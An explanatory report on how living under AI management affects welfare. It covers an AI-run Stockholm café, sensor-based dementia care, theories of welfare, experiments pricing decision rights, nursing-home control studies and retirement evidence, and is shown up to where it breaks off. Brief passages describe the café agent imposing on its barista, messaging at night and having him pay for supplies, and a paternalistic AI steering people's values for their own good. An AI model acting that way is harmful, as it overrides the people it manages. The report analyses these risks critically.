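# The welfare of people living under AI management, even when the system is benevolent

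## What it means to live under an AI-run system, and how welfare is measured

An AI-managed environment is one where software makes or enforces decisions about the people in it, such as their working hours, surroundings or care. Warehouses and delivery platforms are familiar examples. How these environments affect welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, is still an open question. The hardest part is whether software designed to benefit people can still make their lives worse.

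Kajetan Grzelczak is a barista at Andon Café in Stockholm. The San Francisco startup Andon Labs opened the café in April 2026 as an experiment and put an AI agent, a program that plans and acts largely by itself, in charge. The agent is called Mona and runs on Google's Gemini model. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details alone. Mona obtained permits, found suppliers, advertised for staff and hired Grzelczak after a 30-minute interview.

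The barista has given two rather different accounts of Mona, his AI boss. Farrant (2026), in *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*, quotes him calling Mona "surprisingly a good boss". He can voice opinions and add his own items to the menu, and he finds the job nicer than his earlier café jobs. Zakavati reports in *Can AI run a café?* that the pay is good, but the barista complains that Mona messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases out of his own pocket.

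Both accounts can be true, though neither is strong evidence, since an employee talking to reporters about his current employer has reasons to be polite. The café is also a mild case, because Mona manages only his working life and Andon Labs says it would have stepped in if the pay had been poor. Nor is Mona strictly benevolent, because its goal is profit and its friendliness is only a manner. But the café shows that one arrangement can be good for a person in some respects and bad in others, so any verdict depends on which respects count.

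### Advising, watching and deciding

Some software only advises, and a person decides. Some watches people and alerts other people, who decide. Some decides.

Heather White, who is 86 and has vascular dementia, lives in an AI-supervised environment, where software monitors her but humans still make the decisions. Taylor's *I track my mum, 86, with an AI monitor* describes sensors that record how often White moves between rooms, uses the bathroom, opens the fridge or goes out of the front door. The software learns her normal pattern and alerts her daughter, Rhona D'Arcy, who lives three hours' drive away, when something looks unusual. D'Arcy then phones, or asks a carer or relative to visit. White is adamant that she does not want to sell her home and move into care, and the sensors help her stay at home.

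Monitoring and deciding overlap. Software that selects which events a human sees has already made a decision, and a manager who accepts every recommendation is leaving the decisions to the software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), a law on work that people get through apps such as Uber, distinguishes systems that monitor workers from systems that "take or support" decisions about their pay, hours or assignments. The second category includes both systems that advise and systems that decide, presumably because the difference can disappear in practice. However, the directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

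Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a finer scale, with five levels defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the AI for help; a consultant gives feedback on a plan that the AI makes and carries out; an observer mostly watches. The authors argue that developers choose the level, and that even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each step. But "user" here means whoever issues the request, which in the café is Andon Labs, so the scale leaves out Grzelczak. An agent could ask its owner's approval for everything and still give the people it manages no say.

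It also matters whether people chose the system and whether they can leave. Grzelczak answered an advertisement and can quit. A patient on a locked ward may have had neither option. Some people have only one of the two. Someone may enter a care home willingly and later have no other home to go back to, while a tenant may get a "smart" heating system without being asked but be able to move out. Where people can leave, the unhappy ones do, so a survey of those who remain will overstate how well people fare under the system.

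### Benevolence and four sources of harm

In this report, a benevolent system is one that aims at the welfare of the people under it. It may still make mistakes or act without their consent. It can also be very paternalistic, meaning that it overrides or steers people's choices for their own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues for AI that actively supports human flourishing, but acknowledges that such a system can carry hidden views about the good life, push people towards a narrow set of values and justify this as benevolent. A system that does this may sincerely aim at people's welfare.

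A managed person can end up worse off because the system pursues a bad goal. *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, by Calvo, Peters and colleagues, gives the example of video and social media platforms that sell their users' attention to advertisers. The software serves users only as far as doing so keeps their attention.

The harm can also come from errors. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café, and it sometimes missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blames the limited context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. When old orders drop out of it, the agent has no record of them. Better engineering would fix this.

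Losing control can itself harm people, even when the system's aim is good and its decisions are right. They may resent not having decided, or lose skills they no longer use. Some philosophers also object to living under a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. They call freedom from such power non-domination.

Being watched can do harm even if no decision follows. D'Arcy knows when her mother has had a bad night, and uses that to ask better questions on the phone. Another mother might find being watched this way intolerable. The EU directive limits monitoring itself, barring platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations and from collecting data on them while they are off duty.

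One way to separate these is to imagine the same system with a perfect aim and no errors, and ask what is still wrong. Mona might not have sent the midnight messages if it had kept proper track of the time, or if its goal had included the barista's sleep. With both fixed, Grzelczak would still have a boss he cannot overrule, though he does not seem to mind that much. In most real cases nobody can run this test, so a study that finds unhappy workers in an automated warehouse does not by itself show whether the software, the targets or the cameras made them unhappy.

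### Autonomy, agency and perceived control

"Control" can refer to autonomy, agency or perceived control. Autonomy is directing one's life by one's own values and reasons. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, distinguish this from the feeling of autonomy, which can be mistaken, and from the "functional" autonomy of a robot vacuum cleaner, which only means it runs without an operator. Agency is the capacity to act and affect what happens. Perceived control is a person's belief that they can affect their situation, whether or not they can.

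A man who hands his finances to an adviser after careful thought gives up some agency but keeps his autonomy. An office worker who turns a thermostat dial that connects to nothing has perceived control but no agency. Staff whose complaints would change the rota, but who believe nobody reads them, have agency without perceived control. Evidence about one of the three does not necessarily apply to the others. This matters because perceived control is by far the easiest for an experimenter to alter, while the philosophical arguments are mostly about autonomy.

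### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which disagree about how well life is going for someone who is contented, healthy and in good company but decides nothing. Where she lives, a competent and well-meaning system settles everything from her meals to her social calendar.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. By that standard, this woman is doing well, and control matters only through its effects on how she feels. If she would become bored within a year, that counts against the arrangement. The standard objection uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a delightful but illusory life.

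On the desire theory, a life goes well when people get what they want. If an AI system runs a woman's household and she always hated arranging things, she is better off with the system, but if she wanted to run the household herself, being in a good mood does not make up for losing that. The case is harder if her wants have shrunk to fit what the system offers, which philosophers call adaptive preference. Some desire theorists therefore count only what she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. Someone then has to decide what that is, and the role could easily fall to an AI system that is confident in its own judgment.

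The remaining family of theories holds that certain things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and, very often, autonomy. John Stuart Mill, as Calvo and colleagues note, counted self-determination among the central elements of wellbeing. If autonomy is on the list, the woman lacks a real good, though the other goods might outweigh its absence. The weakness of this view is that someone has to decide what goes on the list, and a system that enforces one is paternalist almost by design.

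The claim that losing control is itself a harm can mean two things. One is that people feel or function worse when others decide for them, even if the decisions are good, a claim experiments can test. The other is that losing control harms people even if the loss never shows up in their mood, survey answers or health. Experiments can't settle this second claim, and a hedonist will deny it.

### How researchers measure welfare

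*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of how people fare without paid work, lists the main measures of welfare. The right-hand column below adds what each is likely to miss when software is in charge.

| Measure | What researchers ask or record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How people feel now, or felt during each part of the previous day | Losses that cause no bad feeling |
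| Life satisfaction | Agreement with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" | Expectations that have dropped |
| Sense of purpose | Ratings of purpose, personal growth and autonomy | Whether control matters for anything else, since autonomy is already part of the score |
| Clinical scales | Screening questionnaires and diagnoses of anxiety or depression | Anything short of illness |
| Health | Physical functioning, disease, deaths, memory tests | How life feels |

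Mood and life satisfaction, which together make up subjective wellbeing, often diverge, and unemployment is the best-documented example. Losing a job lowers people's life satisfaction and harms their mental health. Yet some research finds that the day-to-day mood of unemployed people is about the same as that of people with jobs. This seems to be because many people do not enjoy working and the unemployed have more time for leisure. However, in a Danish study of plant closures, mortality among workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher in the year of the job loss and still 11% higher twenty years later.

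Life satisfaction also depends on the standard people compare their lives with, and that standard can change even when their circumstances don't. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people can become happier on reaching retirement age, when they are no longer expected to have a job, even if their income and routine stay the same.

None of these people lived under AI management, so the figures are not direct evidence about it. But they show how a system that takes over both chores and decisions could improve someone's mood while lowering their satisfaction with life. A company that measured only mood would report a success, and hedonists would have some reason to agree. Self-reports have another weakness in these settings, because people may answer guardedly when the system that asks the questions also sets their shifts.

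### Reactance and self-determination theory

Reactance, which Jack Brehm described in 1966, is one psychological account of why losing control might hurt. When a freedom people believe they have seems threatened, they feel an urge to resist and win it back. The urge grows with the importance of the freedom and the severity of the threat. People may do the forbidden thing, resent whoever forbade it, or want the lost option more than they did before.

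If Brehm is right, a system's good intentions will do little to prevent resistance, and people may resist sound advice given as an order more than poor advice given as a suggestion. People should be most hostile where software replaces a freedom they are used to, and only slightly hostile if they never had it. It would count against the theory if people valued an option no more after losing it than before, or if those who had never had the freedom reacted the same way as those who lost it.

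Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is based on psychological needs. *Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (Calvo, Peters and Ryan, 2018) lists three: autonomy (acting in accordance with one's goals and values), competence (feeling able and effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). If the theory is right, environments that frustrate these needs cause distress. People can willingly depend on a system and still be autonomous in this sense, so a system need not harm them if they endorse its decisions. But they can feel controlled even by a system they signed up for. The theory also predicts harm to competence and relatedness. Drivers who always follow a satnav may lose the ability to find their way, and people may become lonelier when software replaces a human manager or carer.

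A large body of evidence supports the theory. Calvo and colleagues cite studies from workplaces, classrooms, clinics and sports fields in which people who experienced more autonomy also showed more persistence, better performance and greater wellbeing. But Ryan is a co-author of both papers and of the theory, and where the studies compare one self-report with another, a cheerful temperament could lead people to report both more autonomy and more wellbeing. It is also easy to explain results after the fact by saying that any managed person who thrives must have endorsed the management. A fair test has to measure endorsement separately, before the outcome is known. The theory would be seriously weakened if people who had no say and did not endorse the arrangement did just as well over the years on mood, satisfaction and health alike.

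The two accounts differ about people who have never had a say, such as a worker whose first and only boss has been an algorithm. Brehm's theory predicts little resistance from that worker, while self-determination theory predicts that the worker is worse off whether or not they complain. The accounts also differ on how much explanations help. If Deci and Ryan are right, giving people reasons they accept should remove much of the harm, whereas under reactance theory even a well-explained order could still irritate them.

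## Experiments that put a price on deciding for oneself

In a real workplace, it is rarely possible to tell whether people dislike a decision or dislike not having made it. Economists can separate the two with small games played for real money, in which participants compare options that have the same odds and payoffs and differ only in who decides. If people give up money to decide for themselves, the amount measures what deciding is worth to them.

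### The value of a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) built probably the most careful of these games in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. The two players are a principal, who starts with the right to decide, and an agent. There are two projects, one better for the principal and one better for the agent. Whoever decides picks a project and a level of effort. Effort is just a number, and a higher one uses up more points but makes the project more likely to succeed.

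The principal writes down what she will do if she keeps the right to decide. She also names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let him decide instead. The agent picks his project and effort without seeing this minimum, which works like a secret reserve price at an auction. If his effort reaches it, his decisions count for both of them, and otherwise hers do. She has no reason to bluff, because if she sets the minimum too high she may keep the right when she would rather have handed it over, and if she sets it too low she may hand it over on terms she dislikes.

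At exactly her minimum, keeping the right and giving it up are equally good to her. To separate the value of deciding from any dislike of risk or concern for what the agent earns, a later part of the experiment presents participants with the same two gambles. The chances and both people's payoffs are unchanged, but a random draw now settles the outcome instead of anyone's decision. For each gamble, participants state the smallest sure sum they would take in its place, called the certainty equivalent. The value of the decision right is the difference between the two sums.

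Suppose (with invented numbers, and ignoring the cost of effort) that a principal has a 60% chance of 200 points if she keeps the right to decide, and that the agent's favourite project would pay her 150 if it succeeded. She agrees to hand over the right only if his effort makes success at least 90% likely. Later, when no decision rights are at stake, she values a 60% chance of 200 points as much as a sure 100, and a 90% chance of 150 points as much as a sure 120. The agent's gamble is therefore worth 20 points more to her than her own. But her 90% minimum implies that she treated the two as equal when her authority was at stake, so she must have valued that authority at 20 points, or 20% of the value of her own gamble.

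In the real data, a large majority of participants put a positive value on deciding. The gap averaged 16.7% of the sure sum people would accept for the gamble they controlled, which is not quite the same as 16.7% of the expected payoff. On average, someone else's decisions had to be about a sixth better than the participants' own before they would give up control.

The agent in this game is only loosely like a benevolent AI system, because he has his own favourite project. The principal's choice also determines the agent's earnings, so she may be paying partly for power over him. A resident who wants to choose her own bedtime is seeking control only over her own affairs.

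### Betting on oneself

In a simpler game, the decision maker has power over nobody else. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had participants choose between two bets. One paid out if the participant answered a quiz question correctly, and the other if a partner answered a different question correctly. Participants also estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Based on those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. Participants did so in 64.9%.

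Someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of winning $10 by betting on herself, and a 70% chance by betting on her partner, gives up $1 of an expected $7, or about 14%, if she bets on herself. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control. This is close to the figure from the other game, which used a quite different method.

People also bet on themselves out of overconfidence. In the 2012 working paper version of *The Control Premium*, participants chose to control their payoff 20% more often than money-maximizers with accurate beliefs would have done. Overconfidence explained some of this excess, but 34% of it could be explained only by a wish for control. Seeing their results might persuade people who overrate their own judgment to hand decisions to software, but people who knowingly pay for control already understand the cost.

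### When someone imposes a minimum

The participants so far started with a right and could sell it. For people under management, somebody else usually decides how much freedom they get. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied that situation in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. The agent receives 120 points and the principal receives none. The agent can pass on any number of points, and the principal gets two for each one passed on. Before the agent chooses, the principal can either leave him free or force him to give at least a small amount.

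A selfish agent gives nothing when he is free to choose and only the minimum when the principal imposes one, so a principal who expects agents to be selfish should always impose it. Falk and Kosfeld ran the game with three different minimums and asked agents how much they would give with and without the minimum.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift if left free | Average gift under the minimum |
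|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

With the 5-point minimum, control cut the principal's average earnings from about 50 points to about 24. Only the 20-point minimum was high enough to offset the loss of goodwill. Most agents reduced their gift in response to control, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

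In another version, the experimenters set the 10-point minimum themselves, and agents gave more than when the principal had chosen to impose it. The minimum was the same, so the restriction alone cannot explain the difference. Agents were reacting to a person who could have trusted them and didn't. It is unclear which version a software rule resembles. Workers might treat a limit in an app as a rule of the game that nobody aimed at them personally, or they might remember that a manager bought the app and switched the limit on.

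The evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence about its size. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the two milder versions four times, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but the costs were usually too small to cancel out the benefit of the minimum. When they paid participants a flat fee, so that nobody's earnings depended on the choices, the hidden costs did outweigh the benefits. People apparently show more resentment of control when it doesn't reduce their earnings, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask how people would feel about an AI boss.

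### Handing the decision to a machine or to a person

The newer studies mostly suggest that people are more willing to hand decisions to software than to other people, though this depends on who is choosing. If people simply disliked machines deciding, we would expect the opposite.

The most recent study, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), asked people which tasks they would give to AI agents at work and in everyday life, and how much they trusted the agents compared with human workers and mixed teams. In their own words, many participants said they wanted the AI to do large parts of a task while they kept oversight or the final say. These were stated preferences, so participants did not have to give anything up to express them.

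*Choose Your Agent* (2026) put people in multi-party negotiations where an AI could advise them, coach them or bargain on their behalf as a delegate. They preferred the advisor, even though the delegate brought economic gains. Those who liked the advisor gave reasons such as "I still have full control", while those who liked the delegate were glad of less mental work. The experiment did not test the paper's explanation, offered after the results, that losing authority put people off more than the money attracted them. Some participants rejected the AI altogether because they did not trust bots, which is a different motive from wanting to keep authority.

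*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) is the largest direct comparison, with 5,639 participants in two studies. Participants chose between two real donations, either $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was the default, and the experimenters paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand over the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant.

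In the initial study, mostly with students, 17% handed the choice to the AI and 6.75% to the person. In samples chosen to represent the German and American populations, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. People delegated to the AI more often than to a person, but more than seven in ten still decided for themselves when the AI was on offer.

Among the students who delegated to the AI, 44% said they did so because it would make a better decision, while hardly anyone gave that reason for choosing the human delegate. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. Hüholt and Szech had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it was imitating other people.

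Participants wanted to get rid of the decision, and the harder they found it, the more often they delegated it. In the larger study, 16.8% of those who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41.0% of those who found it very difficult. People can evidently place a negative value on the right to decide when the choice is unpleasant, concerns other people and doesn't affect their own pay. The control premium may apply mostly to decisions people like making.

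Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two paid experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants could delegate to both an AI agent and a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, had people weigh control over a decision against a better outcome, with algorithms and humans as the possible decision-makers, and found that the weights depended on the context. There may be no fixed amount that people will give up in results to keep control.

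All of these participants held the decision and could keep it. The workers in Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, come closest to managed people. They did some tasks for pay and then chose whether a human manager or an algorithm would pick between them and another worker for a job. They chose the human more often. Knowing that the algorithm ignored gender made them more likely to choose it, but a detailed explanation of how it worked made no difference. So people may gladly pass a burden to a machine and still want a person to judge them, and a system's makers should not treat willingness to delegate as consent to being judged by a machine.

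### Regret, distrust and ambiguity

Several other motives, such as regret, could produce a control premium even if nobody valued control for itself. A person may keep a decision because she would regret trusting someone who then failed her. But she may equally give it away so that a bad result is not her fault. Hüholt and Szech told participants in advance that if they delegated, they would never learn which donation went ahead. This ruled out regret over the outcome, and very likely made delegating more comfortable than it would be for somebody who has to live with the result.

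Distrust is a weaker general explanation. Bartling and colleagues let principals set the minimum effort themselves, so a lazy agent could not cheat them. Owens and colleagues asked people for estimates to account for their doubts about their partners. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf told participants that the agents were better, and participants favoured the machine agent over the human one, which would be surprising if distrust of machines were the main obstacle. But participants may not have fully believed what they were told about the agents, and the workers who preferred a human manager show that distrust can still matter when the algorithm judges the person choosing.

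Ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds themselves, is harder to rule out. A participant may say that she and her partner each have a 60% chance, while being fairly sure about herself and only guessing about her partner. She may then bet on herself to avoid relying on the guess, and the quiz game does not obviously exclude this. The design with the minimum effort is less vulnerable to this problem because the minimum turns the agent's effort into a known chance of success.

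Yet ambiguity can also make people more willing to delegate. In the donation experiment, participants who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech think people convinced themselves that the AI was more capable to justify handing over responsibility. The difference is small, but it did not appear when the possible delegate was human.

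People may also care which algorithm decides for them. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of lottery experiments run with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer, reports that most people were willing from the start to delegate to an algorithm that simply maximized expected winnings. Clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to infer their preferences from their earlier choices. After a round that paid nothing, people tended to abandon the second algorithm but not the first. The experiments included no human delegate, so they don't show whether people would rather delegate to a machine or a person. They do suggest that people won't necessarily prefer a system that tailors decisions to their tastes over one that follows a simple rule.

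### What an hour in a laboratory leaves out

These games measure how much people will pay to keep control. On the desire theory of welfare, satisfying that preference directly makes them better off. A hedonist would ask whether the people who kept control enjoyed their hour more. The prices don't measure that, since someone might pay for control every time and feel more tired for having it.

The figure of a sixth also can't be scaled up to a whole life, because the stakes in these experiments are small and each participant makes only a handful of choices, which the experimenters designed to be interesting. Life under an AI system involves thousands of decisions, most of them dull, such as when to reorder milk. People might gladly give up nearly all of them but care intensely about a few. Or they might mind the cumulative loss, even if they wouldn't object to losing any single decision. A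 game with one or two decisions can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The price people put on control could rise or fall over time. They may get used to a system that decides well, or lose the skills they would need to take over again. After some years, a low price might mean only that they have come to want less. Self-determination theory predicts harm that builds up as needs go unmet, while reactance should be strongest when the freedom disappears, so an hour-long experiment is at best a fair test of reactance.

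The lab participants also agreed to take part, knew the rules and went home afterwards with their money. Those who were deciding had the right to decide before anyone asked them to give it up, and people often ask more for something they hold than they would pay to get it. A worker whose schedule has always come from an app has no such right to give up, and would have to buy it from an employer who may not be offering it.

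## Care homes and retirement, when people gain or lose control

Nursing home residents live under other people's decisions every day, often for the rest of their lives, while players in a laboratory game go home after an hour. Staff set meal and bath times, keep the medicines and mostly want residents to do well, so a good home is a benevolent managed environment run by humans. In the 1970s psychologists began experiments in nursing homes, changing how much residents decided and recording their mood, health and deaths, sometimes for years.

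### Two floors of a nursing home

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the best-known experiment in a care home in Hamden, Connecticut, in 1973. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they argued that many residents were frail partly because they had almost no decisions to make, and that some of this frailty might be reversible.

Researchers chose two care-home floors with similar residents and randomly assigned each a treatment. The home's administrator then held a meeting on each floor. She told the fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves. According to *Flipping Patients and Frames*, they could decide such things as how to arrange their furniture. They could also choose which of two evenings to see a film and whether to take a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed what the staff would do for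 the residents. The staff would tell them which evening to see the film, and nurses would water the plants they were given.

Both speeches were kind. Much of the speech to the fourth floor gave residents permission to do things they could probably have done anyway, so the experiment changed their perceived control a good deal but their agency only a little.

The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, a catalogue entry on the experiment, reports that average happiness on the fourth floor rose from 6.31 a week before the meeting to 6.65 three weeks after it, while on the second floor it fell from 5.99 to 5.84. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but the figures cover only 45 people, with 51% non-response. Nurses judged that 93% of the fourth-floor residents had improved overall and that 71% of those on the second floor had become more debilitated.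 Ten fourth-floor residents entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, compared with one from the second floor.

Every floor heard a speech, which makes the result hard to interpret. Responsibility may have helped the residents of the fourth floor, but hearing how thoroughly the staff would take care of everything may also have harmed those on the second. The possible harm is more worrying for an AI-managed home, because its makers would probably advertise it in much the same words.

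### Seven deaths and thirteen

Rodin and Langer went back after 18 months and published the results in 1977. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents as more sociable and active than the others, but the study became famous for its findings on deaths among the residents.

| Floor | Residents | Died within 18 months | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (responsible for themselves) | 47 | 7 | 14.9% |
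| Second (staff responsible for them) | 44 | 13 | 29.5% |

Rodin and Langer gave this difference a z-score of 3.14, meaning it was 3.14 standard errors away from no effect. Chance alone would produce a score that extreme in fewer than two of every thousand studies. A year later they published a correction. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, quotes it as lowering the score to 1.73 and calling the outcome "only marginally significant". Green (2014), a psychologist who looked up the original notice, gives 1.74 and a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a gap this large would occur about 8% of the time if the speeches made no difference.

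The difference in deaths between the two floors was not statistically significant. Green's chi-square test gives 2.84, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, with a p-value of about 0.09. Fisher's exact test, which is more suitable for small numbers, gives about 0.13. Residents of the fourth floor were half as likely to die, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.22 to 1.15, so the data fit anything from a 78% lower death rate to a 15% higher one. If two of the thirteen second-floor deaths had happened on the fourth floor instead, the death rates would have been 19% on the fourth floor and 25% on the second, and probably nobody would have remarked on the difference.

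Even these figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the tests treat the 91 residents as if the experimenters had randomly assigned each one separately, when they randomly assigned only the two floors. Hall points out that one floor might have had fitter residents, more sunshine or better staff. If one floor was a healthier place to live, there was a 50% chance that the responsibility speech would be given there.

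Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, which goes too far, because a study with groups this small would miss a real halving of the death rate more often than it would detect one. James Coyne, a psychologist and a severe critic of Langer's later work, calls the effect "likely spurious", which is a safer judgment. McKelvie (2014), who had taught the two studies for years, accepted the problem with the mortality result but argued that deaths were only a small part of the outcomes and that the rest of the design still looked respectable. He noted that the raters did not know which treatment residents had received. That protects against biased ratings, but not against differences between the floors that existed before the study.

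The evidence that the speech and the plant improved mood and activity for some weeks is fairly good for its time, but the evidence that they saved lives is weak. Popular accounts often treat the survival finding as the stronger one. Grierson writes in *What If Age is Nothing But a Mind-Set?* that twice as many residents in the responsible group were still alive, but the survival rates were 85% in that group and 70% on the other floor.

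### Visits by appointment

In 1976, the psychologist Richard Schulz published an experiment that separated the effect of control from the effect of knowing what is coming. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home, individually rather than by floor, to four groups of ten. University students visited three of the groups over about two months. Residents in the first group decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted. The second group knew the times in advance but had no say in them. The third group received visits without warning, and the fourth had no visits. Schulz matched the visits so that the three visited groups had about the same amount of company.

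The residents who controlled the visits ended up healthier, more active and in better spirits than those who had surprise visits or none, but the residents who merely knew the timetable did about as well. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest extra benefit from control. Still, the result makes it hard to credit control itself. It suggests that a home, or scheduling software, might provide much of the benefit by publishing the timetable and sticking to it.

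The students stopped visiting when the study ended. In 1978, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported how the residents were doing 24, 30 and 42 months later. The residents who had controlled or predicted their visits had declined steeply in health and in staff ratings of their zest for life. Those who had gained little during the study had stayed about the same.

Giving people control and then withdrawing it may be worse than never giving it. A trial can improve the lives of everyone in it and still leave them worse off after it ends, which Schulz and Hanusa treated as an ethical problem for their own field. They also tried to explain why the gains in Langer and Rodin's Connecticut study seemed to last while the gains in their own disappeared. They suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents could credit themselves for their improvement and still had their rooms and plants when the researchers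 left, whereas Schulz's residents had improved because of students who then left.

But the residents who only knew the timetable also declined, though they never had any control to lose. Perhaps they were harmed by losing a pleasure they had come to count on. Reactance theory does not fit especially well either, since it predicts anger and resistance, and these residents seem to have declined quietly. The groups were so small that none of these explanations has much support.

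Whichever explanation is right, the risk is greater with software. A nursing home that takes choices away has to get its staff to change their habits, and some nurses will keep bending the rules for residents they like. A software update can take away every resident's choice of bath time overnight, and a company that runs out of money can end the service. Anyone who tests an AI-managed home should probably decide beforehand what happens to the residents when the test ends.

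### What later studies of older people found

Later research has mostly observed and interviewed older people rather than experimenting on them. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review of such studies, found that residents meant ordinary things by autonomy. They wanted to decide what they ate and wore, when they slept, whether they went outdoors, who visited them and how they spent their money. They saw having these choices as a sign of respect and said it improved their wellbeing.

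Someone with a job and three children might be glad never to think about breakfast again, but choosing it may be an important decision for a care home resident who has few others left to make.

*The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes an American care home that let residents control such matters as when they got up and had breakfast. It also reports that adverse health events fell after a change to a more homelike layout and routine. Because the layout and routine changed together, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from residents having more control.

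Large surveys give mixed results. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* followed a national sample for 12 years and found that people with a stronger sense of control were less likely to die, after adjusting for age and other factors. The paper calls the link causal because changes in people's sense of control went with changes in their risk of death. But illness could produce the same pattern, since it both shortens lives and makes people feel less in control. Statistical adjustment removes only the effects of illness that researchers have measured.

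*Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* found that, in a sample of very old people, believing in one's own control did not significantly predict survival. Fatalism, the belief that chance or outside forces decide what happens, may even have been protective. One speculative explanation in the paper is that accepting limited opportunities helps when few goals are still within reach. If so, a system that kept pressing choices on a 95-year-old who would rather be looked after might be doing her a disservice, even if it respected her autonomy.

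### Chosen and forced retirement

Retirement is a looser analogy for AI management than a care home is, because retirees lose a boss without gaining a new one. But far more people retire, and researchers have followed them in large surveys for decades. Chan and colleagues review much of this evidence.

Over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that tracked people through the transition to retirement, wellbeing barely changed for about 70% of them. For about 25% it fell and then recovered, and for about 5% it rose steadily, often after they left stressful or unhappy circumstances. The study found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently. However, it included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some of the worst cases.

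Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they had to stop working, for example because of poor health, a layoff or a relative who needed care. According to Chan and colleagues, their wellbeing declines much as it does for unemployed people. Across countries, people who chose to retire report better physical and mental health than those who did not, even after researchers control for health, income, type of job and life events. The review does not give an overall size for this difference.

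Retirees also decide for themselves whether to call their retirement "forced", and those who are unhappy may be more inclined to say they never wanted it. A builder who retires because of a ruined back has lost both his health and his choice about when to stop working, and a survey cannot fully separate the effects of the two. But researchers see a similar pattern when they sort people by their reasons for leaving. Those who retired to spend time with their families or pursue their own interests did not show the steep drop in mental health found among those pushed out by employers or illness.

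A study of mothers better separates the effect of an arrangement from the effect of choosing it. The most important factor was whether a mother's situation matched her wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job had the poorest adjustment, worse than mothers who worked because they needed the money but would have preferred to be at home. This suggests that two people given identical schedules by the same software could fare very differently depending on whether they wanted the arrangement, as self-determination theory predicts.

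Other people's expectations also seem to matter, as well as choice. Unemployed people who become happier at retirement age seem to do so because others no longer expect them to work, and one European study found a 23% fall in depression as people passed their country's early retirement age. Some of the unhappiness that researchers attribute to lost control may therefore be embarrassment, which might fade if everyone lived under the same system.

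Retiring can also cause harm that contented retirees may not notice. One study used differences in pension rules between countries to show that early retirement causes a significant drop in cognitive ability, and later work confirmed this within the US and the UK. Chan and colleagues interpret this as "use it or lose it". This is probably the evidence in their review most relevant to a benevolent system that takes over a competent person's affairs, because the person could report in every survey that life was good while becoming less and less able to manage without the system.

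A small amount of activity may be enough to provide some of the benefits of work. Older people who volunteer for as little as one hour a week tend to have better health and life satisfaction, especially if they feel appreciated. Healthier people are also more likely to volunteer, but the finding makes it slightly less implausible that caring for a houseplant could do some good.

Lottery winners have the most choice of anyone in the review. Between 85% and 89% of them go on working, even after wins that averaged $7.2 million in one American study. In Sweden, many winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cut their hours. Most of these people could have left their boss for good, but they kept the job and used the money to gain some control over their time. This suggests that people who can afford to leave find being managed quite tolerable.

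### Depending on a provider

Chan and colleagues look to marriage for evidence of what happens to people who can't afford to leave. Women with their own income are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but financial independence does not raise the divorce rate among women who are satisfied with theirs. Because satisfied wives don't use their ability to leave, its value to them doesn't show up in their behaviour.

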